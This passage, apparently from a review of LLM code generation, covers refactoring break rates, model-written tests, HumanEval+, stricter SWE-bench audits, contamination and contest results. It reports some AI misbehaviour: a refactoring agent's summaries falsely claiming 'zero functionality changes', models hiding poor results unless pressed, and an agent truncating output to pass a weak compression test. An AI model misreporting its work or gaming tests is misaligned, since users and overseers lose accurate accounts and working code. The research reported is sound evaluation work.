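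Part of the agent's safety came from doing less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied spacing, and it improved the structure of 22% of the files without breaking them, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone. Its summaries of the work included the phrase "zero functionality changes", which was untrue for some of the files. (Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the quality score they used to judge structure. The break rates don't depend on that score.)

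Even these figures may be too favourable, because a rewrite can change behaviour in ways the tests miss. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) compared the outputs of the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 to 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites by six models, 933 gave a different output from the original at least once, as did 18.6% of GPT-4o's rewrites. The existing tests passed 202 of the 933. The criterion is strict, since one mismatch on an unusual input is enough, but the prompt had told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

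If GPT-4 broke code about as often as these two related models did, perhaps 40 to 50 of the 274 files would have behaved differently after it cleaned them up. This is a rough guess, because GitHub files are not much like benchmark problems.

### A hundred programs with their own tests

In the self-testing experiment, Poldrack and colleagues did look at the code's behaviour. They had GPT-4 invent 20 programming problems in each of five fields: statistics and data science, physics, theoretical computer science, ecology, and economics. They then asked it to solve each problem and write tests for every function in its solution. One problem was to simulate how predator and prey numbers rise and fall together, using a standard pair of equations.

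Of the 100 programs, 97 ran without an error. GPT-4 wrote a median of three tests for each. The tests executed all of the code in 60 of the programs, at least 50% in 94, and never less than 40%. Longer programs tended to have slightly lower coverage.

When the team ran the tests, 45 programs passed all of them and 55 failed at least one. In 47 cases the program returned a different value from the one the test specified. In ten cases the test required the program to stop with an error, for instance because of a nonsensical input, but it carried on. Six cases involved other errors, such as a division by zero. These categories add up to more than 55 because some programs failed in more than one way. The slides give 46 passes and 54 failures.

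Comparing the counts on the slides shows that test coverage is weak evidence of correctness. If 60 programs had full coverage and 54 failed, then at least 14 failed even though their tests had executed every line. Coverage also doesn't detect missing code, so a program that should reject a negative population but has no code to do so can still reach 100%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 55% of the programs were wrong, because GPT-4 had written the tests too.

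| Program | Expected value in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pass |
| Right | Wrong | Fail |
| Wrong | Right | Fail, if the input brings out the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually fail, but pass if both contain the same error |

Many of the 47 mismatches may well have been faults in the tests. GPT-4 could not run code, so it had to recall each expected value or work it out as it wrote. That is manageable for the average of three numbers but nearly impossible for a predator population after a hundred simulation steps. Poldrack and colleagues did not trace the failures to their causes, which would have meant debugging dozens of programs, so the accuracy of the code remains unknown. They advised letting GPT-4 build the test framework but having someone who knows the field choose the examples.

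### Two speeds for leaving Jupiter

The one failure that Poldrack and colleagues explain in full is the escape-velocity test for Jupiter mentioned earlier, in which the function and the test assumed different radii. The formula is

v = √(2GM / r)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and r the distance from its centre. The test supplied a mass of 1.8982 × 10²⁷ kilograms and a radius of 69,911 kilometres. With G = 6.6743 × 10⁻¹¹, 2GM is 2.534 × 10¹⁷. Dividing by the radius in metres gives 3.624 × 10⁹, and the square root is 60,203 metres per second. GPT-4's function returned exactly this, but the test expected 59,565 and allowed a difference of only about 60.

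With the equatorial radius of 71,492 kilometres, the formula gives 59,533 metres per second, which is within the tolerance, so the test would have passed. The speed and the radius that GPT-4 supplied apparently came from sources that used different radii.

The error message made this harder to see. GPT-4 had written the comparison the wrong way round, so the message labelled the function's answer "Expected" and the remembered figure "Obtained". Someone who trusted the labels would have looked first for a fault in the function, even though the function was correct.

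Changing the radius is a good way to make the test pass if the user wants the speed at the equator. Widening the tolerance to 2% also works, but the test would then accept other errors of the same size. The easiest repair is to copy 60,203 from the output into the test. That number happens to be right for the radius supplied, but copying the output would have made the test pass whatever the function had returned.

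### When the program and the test share an error

If GPT-4 had forgotten the 2 in the formula, the function would have returned 42.6 kilometres per second, the speed of a circular orbit at that radius. If GPT-4 had also used the wrong formula to work out the expected value, the test would have passed with full coverage. A person who looked up Jupiter in NASA's fact sheet would have noticed the error at once. A passing test that hides an error is more dangerous than a failing one, and nobody knows how many of the 45 passes in 2023 were of this kind.

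In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues measured the danger in Python with five newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They generated 233,300 programs and found 73,785 faulty ones by comparing their behaviour with reference implementations. They set aside the easy faults and kept 6,066 hard ones. A model wrote tests for each of these, and the researchers selected sets of tests that covered as much of the code as all the tests together did.

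A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different output from the correct one. It detects the fault only if the test also fails. Test sets chosen for line coverage triggered about 33% of the faults but detected only 1–2%. In nearly all the triggered cases, the program gave a wrong answer and the test accepted it. The inputs were often good enough, but the tests lacked an independent source of right answers.

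The 1–2% rate applies only to faults that Hamidi and colleagues selected for being hard to find, many from deliberately vague or incomplete requests. Everyday mistakes are much easier to catch. The models were also mostly small and cheap. But the gap between 33% and 1–2% is hard to attribute to this selection of faults, because both figures include the same ones.

Models seem to make this mistake partly because they read the code before writing the test and take what it does for what it should do. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tested this with the faulty and repaired versions of code from open-source Java projects that had contained real errors. When 11 models wrote tests from the faulty version, 3.84% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, compared with 0.46% when they worked from the repaired version. Only 2.98% of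 the tests written from the faulty version exposed the error, compared with 8.51% of those written from the repaired version. The models that wrote the most useful tests from repaired code were also misled most by faulty code, so a more capable model does not automatically solve the problem.

Hiding the code from the model while it writes tests is a partial remedy. Zhao and colleagues had the model describe what the function was supposed to do, then write tests from that description alone. The share of tests that exposed the error rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and fewer tests required the faulty behaviour. Hamidi and colleagues tried a similar approach using the original task descriptions. Detection rose from 1% to 29% in the best case but did not change in many others. They conclude that people still need to check the tests' expected values.

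Coverage does not reveal these errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation both passes on the faulty code and covers it, so scoring tests by passing and coverage rewards it. Current agents run their tests and revise until everything passes, which has removed most of the visible failures of 2023, but when the code and its test share an error, the test passes and the agent does not revise either one.

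### Writing the tests first and refactoring under them

In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026) combined the two parts of the 2023 work. They used a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines that had grown out of a prototype and had almost no tests. Models first wrote tests that recorded what the application did, then reorganised the code. They were not allowed to change the tests while reorganising, except for details such as a new variable name. The application was written mainly in TypeScript, so the results may not apply directly to Python.

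The models produced 382 tests in hours, which the team would have expected to take weeks. However, when the models had only coverage as a target, nearly 40% of the unit tests they wrote executed code without checking anything useful. The team found these by mutation testing, which puts small deliberate errors into the code, such as changing a plus to a minus, and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the tests are not protecting that code. A developer then reviewed each round of tests, read the failure logs and made corrections where necessary.

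After the reorganisation, the average complexity of a function fell from 2.24 to 2.13. But the number of functions grew from 806 to 1,022, so total complexity rose by about a fifth, and the code became 16% longer. A better sign of improvement is that the part of the application that decides which page to show needed 379 internal imports (links to other parts of the code), down from 893.

Smolić and colleagues report that the application behaved the same after the rewrite. Their evidence is much better than what Poldrack and colleagues had for their 274 files, but it rests on the same tests and the same team's review. In the modules they concentrated on, the tests executed 68% of the lines, so about a third of that code could have changed without any test failing. They also found that the models tended not to mention poor results unless pressed, and they recommend measuring quality with software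 that does not depend on a language model.

Tests of this kind use the old program's output as the expected result, which is right for refactoring, but they cannot catch errors that were already there. If the old application calculated a price wrongly, the new code would have to produce the same wrong price to pass.

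## HumanEval+: the same programs under eighty times as many tests

More than half of GPT-4's programs failed when it tested them itself, but GPT-4 had also supplied the expected values, so either the program or the expected value could have been wrong. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) removed that doubt for short functions by taking every expected value from a program they had written and tested themselves. They kept HumanEval's 164 tasks, used a tool they called EvalPlus to raise the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764, and named the result HumanEval+.

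For each HumanEval task, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description, and writes the rest. One task is to add 1 to every number in a list, which OpenAI's early model Codex solved in about 90% of its attempts. Codex solved another task, summing the odd numbers in even positions, in about 17% of attempts, and a third, unscrambling text that was scrambled in groups of three letters, in about 0.5%. Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where people post solutions to published problems.

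### How one task gets its tests

Task 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer was equivalent to this program:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a) & set(b))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the common elements and sorts them. The last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, presumably to remove duplicates, although none are left by then. Python sets don't preserve order, so this step can undo the sorting.

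The program passed HumanEval's tests. Liu and colleagues print three of them, with the answers [], [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and the program gets all three right by luck. Standard Python stores a small set in a table of eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and normally puts a positive whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order. But 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6, so the program returns [8, 1, 6] when the answer should be [1, 6, 8]. A test whose common elements all lie between 0 and 7 cannot expose the mistake, and people tend to choose small numbers when they write tests by hand.

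Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asked for difficult new ones. Three such prompts gave about thirty inputs per task. ChatGPT did not have to supply the expected values, which models often get wrong when they write whole tests.

A program then generated more inputs from these seeds by type-aware mutation, which makes small changes suited to the type of data. It raises or lowers a whole number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or cuts a piece out of a text. Each new input joins the pool and can be mutated again. Suppose a seed for task 58 is the pair [6, 7, 1] and [6, 8, 1]. ChatGPT's program returns the common elements, 1 and 6, in the right order, but it fails if a mutation raises the 7 to 8 and makes both lists [6, 8, 1]. The target was a thousand new inputs per task, with a time limit of one hour.

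Some mutated inputs make no sense. Python cannot sort a list that mixes numbers and words, for instance, so a crash on such a list would not mean the program is wrong. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote contracts, short conditions such as `assert n > 0` that an input must meet to be used as a test.

The last step is differential testing, which runs the generated program and the reference on the same input and compares the outputs. When both input lists are [6, 8, 1], the reference returns [1, 6, 8] and ChatGPT's program returns [8, 1, 6], so the program fails. Each added test takes almost no extra work because nobody has to work out the correct output, but an error in the reference will make the result unreliable. Dristi and Dwyer later used the same method to compare refactored code with the original.

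### Twenty accepted programs that were wrong

GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks. Of these, 145 (88.4%) passed the old tests and 125 (76.2%) passed the extended ones. So 20 of the programs that passed the old tests, or about one in seven, were wrong.

The 88.4% is much higher than the 67% that OpenAI reported in March 2023. Differences in the model version and the wording of the request may explain the gap. In experiments by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ ranged from 75.0% to 87.8% depending only on the wording.

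Almost all of the 26 models that Liu and colleagues evaluated scored lower on the new tests, and some changed rank. On the old tests, ChatGPT scored 73.2%, the same as the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama and higher than Phind-CodeLlama, another open model, at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT scored 63.4%, below both WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 64.6% and Phind-CodeLlama at 67.1%. The EvalPlus team advises users to look at the size of the drop, which it treats as a sign of how careless a model's code is.

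Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tried adding only a few of the new inputs to the old tests, choosing them in different ways.

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4 programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 145 |
| Reduced set chosen for coverage | 11.3 | 141 |
| Reduced set chosen to catch small errors planted in the reference | 11.4 | 136 |
| Reduced set chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 129 |
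| Reduced set that meets all three criteria | 16.1 | 128 |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764 | 125 |

Tests chosen for branch coverage exposed only four of the twenty wrong programs. Branch coverage counts the alternative paths through the code that the tests run, which is a little stricter than counting lines. Tests that other models' programs had failed exposed sixteen, so GPT-4's mistakes were mostly ones that other models also made. A person checking generated code could therefore find more mistakes with a few inputs known to cause failures in models' code than with many arbitrary ones.

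The one-in-seven figure has a wide margin of error. Even if the 164 tasks were a random sample of short programming problems, the true share of wrong programs among those accepted could be from about 9% to 20%. GPT-4 made only one attempt per task, to save time and money, and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Other attempts might have failed on different tasks.

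Even with 764 tests, some of the 125 programs that passed may be wrong on an untested input. The opposite error is also possible. Liu and colleagues complain that many HumanEval descriptions are vague about which inputs to expect, so a program may fail because the model read the description differently.

The tasks also differ greatly from a researcher's script. They are single functions whose descriptions mostly specify the desired behaviour, so they measure accuracy but almost nothing about validity. More test inputs alone would not have caught the faulty hurdle model in Poldrack's session.

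### Errors in the human solutions

Liu and colleagues checked HumanEval's human-written reference solutions by writing new ones for all 164 tasks and comparing the outputs of the two sets. They found defects in eighteen of the originals (11%). Ten implemented the task incorrectly, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

Task 124 asks for a function that decides whether a date is valid. The original solution contains this condition for the months with 30 days:

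```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The programmer evidently meant that a date is invalid if the month is one of these four and the day is either below 1 or above 30. But Python evaluates "and" before "or", so it treats the condition as "(the month is one of these four and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". For 31 December 1999, the part in brackets is false because December is not one of the four months, but the day is above 30, so the whole condition is true and the function rejects the date. It also rejects the 31st of every other month that has one. Putting brackets around the two conditions on the day would fix the error.

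None of HumanEval's own tests exposed this bug. If someone had added a test for 31 December and copied the expected value from the reference solution, every correct program would have failed it and any program with the same bug would have passed. An automatically generated input revealed the disagreement, but a person still had to decide which answer was right, as with the two speeds for Jupiter.

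GPT-4 failed HumanEval+ on 39 tasks, or 24%. The original reference solutions, which people had written and published as correct, had a defect rate of 11%. That is not very far below GPT-4's rate, though the two figures come from different procedures and aren't strictly comparable. Human authorship is therefore a poor reason to exempt code or tests from checking. The new references could also contain mistakes, though Liu and colleagues tested them and had the old ones to compare them with.

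### Newer models on short functions

HumanEval scores no longer distinguish the leading models. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), these models score 95% or more, and most of the remaining errors are due to faults in the benchmark. Researchers still use the extended tests; *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), for example, uses them to measure how well GPT-5 and other models revise code over several rounds of conversation.

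The extra tests continued to lower scores for at least one more generation of models. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists CodeTree, a system built on GPT-4o, at 94.5% on HumanEval and 86.0% on HumanEval+. The number of accepted programs fell from 155 to 141, a drop of one in eleven. Jadhav and colleagues, using a plain prompt, measured 79.3% on HumanEval+ for GPT-4o and 89.6% for the later GPT-4.1.

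The best evidence on the models of 2026 comes from a small experiment. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had five models attempt 24 of the tasks three times each, and checked the programs with the extended tests. Of the 360 programs, 22 were wrong, about 6%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got 3% wrong, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 got 12% wrong. The mistakes were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stopped one number too early. The models wrote each program in a single pass, and an agent that ran its code would presumably have caught some of the errors.

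The models did much worse on the other tasks. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote short requests that, like real ones, didn't say what should happen with bad input, and judged the programs by rules that the programmer model never saw. On eight such tasks, 54% of Opus 4.8's programs and 38% of those by two smaller Claude models were correct. One task was to force a number into a range. Given the number 5, a lower limit of 10 and an upper limit of 0, a typical program returns 10, but the hidden rule requires an error message.

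Nobody had told the model about the rule, but a user with such a rule in mind would still have received code that broke it. Haeri and Ghelichi also had a model write tests for the smaller models' programs, 30 of which were faulty. Its tests caught all 30 when it had the rules, but only 18 when it had just the request and an instruction to cover edge cases.

Having a model guess the rules from the request was only a partial substitute. With a plain prompt, the resulting tests caught 47% of the faults. With a prompt that stressed errors and boundary cases, they caught all of the faults but also rejected a third of the correct programs, because the model had invented rules that nobody wanted.

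*Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (2025) introduces HumanEvalNext, which corrects further errors in HumanEval, adds tests and makes the tasks harder. The pass rates of ten models were on average 31% lower than on HumanEval and 20% lower than on HumanEval+. Since the tasks changed too, these drops don't show how many accepted programs had been wrong.

### Stricter tests for whole projects

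Most AI developers now compare their models on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, has 500 problems from real Python projects. The model changes the project's code, and the benchmark checks the result with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. Other solutions can contain errors that those tests miss.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of these problems. They had a model write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, then write plausible wrong solutions so that they could add tests to reject those. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about one in five, of the 11,041 solutions from thirty leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

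One problem required a program to hand a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. Twenty-five solutions never converted the password to text, so they would crash if it were a number, but they passed because the original test used the password "secret". Task 58 had the same kind of gap, since its examples happened to avoid the inputs that would have exposed the error.

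Yao, Wang and colleagues (*TestJack*, 2026) think such tests can be unfair because they may require details of the developers' solution that the request left open. In their own October 2026 audit, an agent reads each accepted solution and writes tests for the faults it suspects. A test counts only if it checks something the request asked for, the reference solution passes and the accepted solution fails. A second agent then reviews the test against the request.

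On SWE-bench Verified, this audit rejected 61 (7.6%) of the 805 accepted solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. Yu and colleagues found a much larger drop, but they used different models and criteria, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become more careful. On DeepSWE, a newer five-language benchmark whose makers wrote the tests specially, the audit rejected 43.5% of the accepted solutions. Across five benchmarks, it rejected 1,545 of 4,487, about a third.

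Some of these solutions look more like attempts to pass the test than oversights. In one task, the program had to produce compressed data, but the test checked only that one result was shorter than another. If the first result wasn't already shorter, the model's code cut it to one byte less than the second, so it was no longer valid compressed data.

The audit's verdicts also depend on how one reads the request. Yao and colleagues tried a shortcut on three of the benchmarks, in which a test found for one solution is also used to judge all the others for the same task. It rejected 1,863 solutions, but the full audit rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to requests that did not make clear what the program should do. In both versions, a language model decides how to interpret the request.

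Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after auditing some of its problems, mostly ones that models often failed. *Vibe Coding* puts the number audited at 138, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. Yet by September the top score was 97%. To pass an overly strict test, a model has to match details of the developers' own solution that the request may not mention. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce from memory the original solution or the exact problem text for some tasks.

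## GPT-4 on contest problems, course exercises and library-heavy tasks

A model that has memorized the published solution to a problem can pass its tests without being able to solve a new one. If a problem was in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score partly measures memory. Contamination is hard to rule out for GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. It is easier to detect with contest problems because contest websites have released new ones for years, so researchers can compare a model's success on problems from before and after its training data ended.

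### Problems from before and after the cutoff

In March 2023, Horace He reported in a tweet that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest website Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with about 8,100 Codeforces problems, split at September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ends. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub.

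The number of times a problem is mentioned on GitHub should affect a model's results only if the model has memorised solutions. For the older problems, each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5%, after allowing for the problem's difficulty, but for the newer problems it made no difference. If popular problems were easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss, GPT-4 should have done better on the popular newer ones too.

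The effect on Codeforces was small, since raising the odds by 4.5% turns a 50% chance into about 51%. It was much larger on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. There the odds rose by 47.8% per step, turning 50% into about 60%. GPT-4 had to give the number without writing a program, and it solved none of the seventy or so puzzles from after the cutoff. Memory is the natural explanation for at least some of its successes on older puzzles, because people normally need a computer to find these numbers.

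Dated problem sets are the usual protection against contamination. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting problems from three contest websites and labels each with its release date, as *Seed-Coder* (2025) explains. A tester can then use only problems newer than the model. HumanEval lacks this protection, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) describes it as increasingly prone to contamination. Even a dated problem is useful only for a while, since the next model may train on it, and the date doesn't help if a model can search the web during the test.

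### GPT-4 against human contestants

In *Comparing Large Language Models and Human Programmers for Generating Programming Code*, Hou and Ji (2024) tested GPT-4 and six other models on past contests from LeetCode and GeeksforGeeks, two websites where people practise for job interviews at technology companies. GPT-4 solved every problem from the four LeetCode contests held before its training cutoff. It did much worse on later ones, so Hou and Ji based their main results on 21 newer LeetCode contests and five from GeeksforGeeks.

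A LeetCode problem comes with a description, examples with expected outputs, limits on the input and a few lines of starter code. Hou and Ji gave GPT-4 five attempts at each problem. In the simplest procedure, they sent the same request every time. In the most successful one, GPT-4 could run its program on the examples before submitting it, and if LeetCode rejected the program, Hou and Ji sent GPT-4 the error message or the failed test cases.

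| Difficulty of the LeetCode problem | Solved when they repeated the request | Solved when GPT-4 could run code and received feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% | 100% |
| Medium | 58% | 86% |
| Hard | 15% | about 33% |

Feedback more than doubled GPT-4's success rate on hard problems, but it still failed on two out of three of them. The rates in the left-hand column are probably reliable, because Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft got almost the same rates in 2023, when they tested GPT-4 on LeetCode problems newer than its training data. Hou and Ji quote that team's success rates within five attempts as 86.2% on easy problems, 60.0% on medium and 14.3% on hard. With a single attempt, the rates were 68.2%, 40% and 10.7%.

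With feedback, GPT-4 ranked above the 85th percentile in 21 of the 26 contests, which is the basis for the claim that it beat 85% of human programmers. In three contests with more than 18,000 participants, it ranked in the top 100.

Most of the opponents were not experts, and Hou and Ji think many were students or professionals with moderate experience. GPT-4's speed also helped its ranking, because LeetCode ranks people by score and then by time, with a five-minute penalty for each wrong submission. Hou and Ji counted one minute per attempt, so a problem that GPT-4 solved on its third attempt counted as 13 minutes, including penalties. The contests lasted 90 minutes, so GPT-4 would have finished ahead of most people who solved the same problems.

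GPT-4 did far worse on Codeforces. OpenAI simulated ten recent contests a hundred times each, with ten attempts per problem, and GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations. So whether it was better than most human contestants in 2023 depended heavily on the contest.

Human graders also gave human work higher marks in a university course. In *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance* (Yeadon, Peach and Testrow, 2024), three people marked physics assignments in Python without knowing who had written them. The students averaged 91.9%, and GPT-4 averaged 81.1% with carefully written prompts. Students presumably had more time than contestants do, and a person marking coursework can give credit for things that an automatic grader ignores.

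### Contests in 2026

An OpenAI system beat all twelve human finalists in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Two of the problems went unsolved by every human finalist. The problems were new and the system had no internet access, so memory can't explain the result. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), people have probably had their last realistic chance of winning such a contest.

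The system still made several failed attempts at the fourth problem and took about three hours to solve it. Without the contest's grader, someone would have had to find out that those attempts were wrong.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured how much a grader helps. Their system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, ahead of the best contestant's 498.27. They ran it before the organisers released the problems to the public, although the olympiad did not supervise the run. (These programs were in C++ rather than Python.)

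On the 2025 problems, a more general version of their model averaged 304 points with one program per problem, well below the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. They then allowed fifty submissions per problem in five rounds. After each round, the model received its programs' scores on each part of the problem and wrote new programs. This raised the average to 502. Simply generating 200 programs and counting the best result on each part gave 505. In both cases the grader picked out the good programs among many bad ones, as the tests did for Codex in 2021.

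### Exercises from a bioinformatics course

In early 2023, Piccolo, Denny and colleagues at Brigham Young University and the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT 184 Python exercises from an introductory bioinformatics course. ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, and solved 139 (75.5%) on the first try (*Evaluating a large language model's ability to solve programming exercises*, 2023). As far as the team knew, almost none of the exercises were public, so they were unlikely to be in ChatGPT's training data.

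When a program failed, the researchers acted like beginners who wanted working code but could not say much about it. They told ChatGPT that the output was wrong, pasted in an error message, or resent the original request. They occasionally suggested a small change but never supplied code. ChatGPT solved 179 exercises (97.3%) within seven attempts.

Some of the early failures were trivial. The course's automatic grader requires the output to match exactly, and in 17 exercises ChatGPT had the right logic but printed something like "Number of worms in the last box: 5" instead of "5". The grader also accepted two programs that did not do what the exercise asked. In one, students were supposed to practise regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, but ChatGPT used a loop to produce the correct output.

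ChatGPT failed to solve the other five exercises in up to ten attempts at each. All five came from the middle or end of the course and combined several skills, such as reading a file, searching text and keeping track of positions in a DNA sequence. One was the final exercise, for which the instructors' solution has 61 lines, nearly twice as many as their solution to any other exercise. For another, ChatGPT's code failed only on a borderline case, a sequence in which exactly 10% of the letters formed the pair "CG".

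Five failures are too few to establish a pattern. The instructors' solutions had a median of seven lines for the unsolved exercises and six for the solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer exercises tended to take more attempts, though. For each attempt, a person had to run the code and reply, which the researchers sometimes found mentally tiring.

These exercises were unusually easy to check because the instructors had already written the solutions and the requests to ChatGPT included the expected output of most tests. A biologist analysing new data has no existing solution or expected output to check the code against.

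Newer models still make mistakes on similar exercises when they have to give the final answer themselves. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 104 problems from Rosalind, a teaching website. GPT-5.2 answered 80 correctly (77%), and GPT-4o, used through the university's chat service, answered 49 (47%). In one problem, GPT-4o had to translate a genetic sequence into a protein. It identified every amino acid in the right order but miscopied them in its final answer, an error that running a program would have avoided.

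### Tasks that combine several libraries

Contest problems mostly need clever algorithms, while scientific scripts mostly call functions from existing libraries. BigCodeBench, published in June 2024, tests the use of libraries with 1,140 Python tasks. Twenty human experts created it with GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025). The tasks cover areas such as computation, plotting and networking. They use 139 libraries, with an average of 2.8 per task, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026).

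The best of the 60 models tested on the benchmark solved about 60% of the tasks, compared with 97% for people. Some failures had little to do with programming skill. Models sometimes left out the import lines given in the request, so their programs could not find the libraries they needed. GPT-4's earlier trouble with outdated functions is another example of programs failing despite sound logic.

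One version of the benchmark describes each task in a detailed, structured comment, and the other gives a short instruction in ordinary language. Klassert (2026) notes in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* that models score 8.5% lower on average with the short instructions. Most people's requests to a chatbot look more like the short version.

BigCodeBench's scores have the same weaknesses as HumanEval's. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports an average of 5.6 tests per task, fewer than in the original HumanEval, so some accepted programs are probably wrong. The tests may also reject some correct programs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an audit, done mostly by language models, that found 552 ambiguous tasks. One test required an exact result that was impossible to produce, so the auditors replaced it with checks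 on the number and names of the files returned.

If nearly half the tasks are ambiguous, it's surprising that people scored 97%. They may have read the descriptions the same way as the benchmark's creators, or many of the ambiguities may not matter in practice. In either case, part of the gap between models and people in 2024 may have come from models guessing wrong about what a task meant, rather than from trouble using the libraries.

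Calling libraries correctly is still difficult for more recent models. *DevBench* (2026) tests code completion in six languages, and one category covers the use of APIs, the functions that a library offers to other programs. The leading models solved 33–38% of the API tasks. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 43.5%. DevBench's tasks are harder than BigCodeBench's, so the lower scores don't mean that models have become worse.

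### Clear requests and hard problems

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, measured the effect of unclear requests by changing the descriptions of HumanEval tasks but not the tests. GPT-4 rewrote each description in three ways: omitting a necessary detail, making it ambiguous, or making it contradict itself. Five researchers reviewed the new versions and corrected the unconvincing ones. GPT-4 then attempted the tasks.

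| Description | Programs that ran without an error | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 73.8% |
| Incomplete | 98% | 45.1% |
| Ambiguous | 99% | 34.8% |
| Contradictory | 95% | 6.7% |

The programs ran almost as often as before, so a user who checked only for crashes would have noticed little. In an example from a similar benchmark, the original request was for the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was removed, the model wrote a function that required the user to supply the area of the base. Models were also poor at recognizing unclear requests. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best models, including GPT-4, scored less than 0.5.

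Results on the contradictory descriptions overstate the problem, because no program can satisfy a request that contradicts itself. Larbi and colleagues also note that GPT-4 may have memorised some HumanEval tasks and failed to recognise them when reworded. But unclear descriptions seem to matter in larger projects too. According to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024), models did much better on SWE-bench after its makers removed poorly defined tasks, although the remaining tasks may also have been easier.

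The contest results show that a task's difficulty affects GPT-4's success even when the request is clear and the answer is quick to check. Every LeetCode problem had a precise description and an automatic grader, but GPT-4 solved all of the easy problems and only a third of the hard ones. Roberts and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did worse on harder Codeforces problems, both before and after its training cutoff.

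How advanced a task sounds seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can do it, as Poldrack's requests showed. A better guide is how many people can do the task. GPT-4 solved over 90% of the contest problems that more than a fifth of human contestants solved, but only 33% of those that fewer than a tenth solved. On Rosalind, GPT-5.2 solved all 20 of the problems that people found easiest and 13 of the 20 they found hardest. But some models failed on problems that most people solved.

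Models also do worse on longer programs. *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's first year, found that it was very good at short scripts with specific instructions but weaker at longer code. Agents can now write much longer programs, but length still lowers their performance. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents have to build a whole Python library from a written description. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in Claude Code, passed 51.8% of the tests for projects of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% for those of 4,000 lines or more.

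Passing every test for a project is much harder. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did best on the same benchmark, passing every test for 22.1% of the 104 projects, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 7.7%. The projects are fairly small and most of the models' scores are close together, so the researchers suspect that something other than difficulty is lowering the scores. They don't identify the cause, but it could be unclear descriptions or overly strict tests.

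## Reproducing published studies with people, with ChatGPT, or with both

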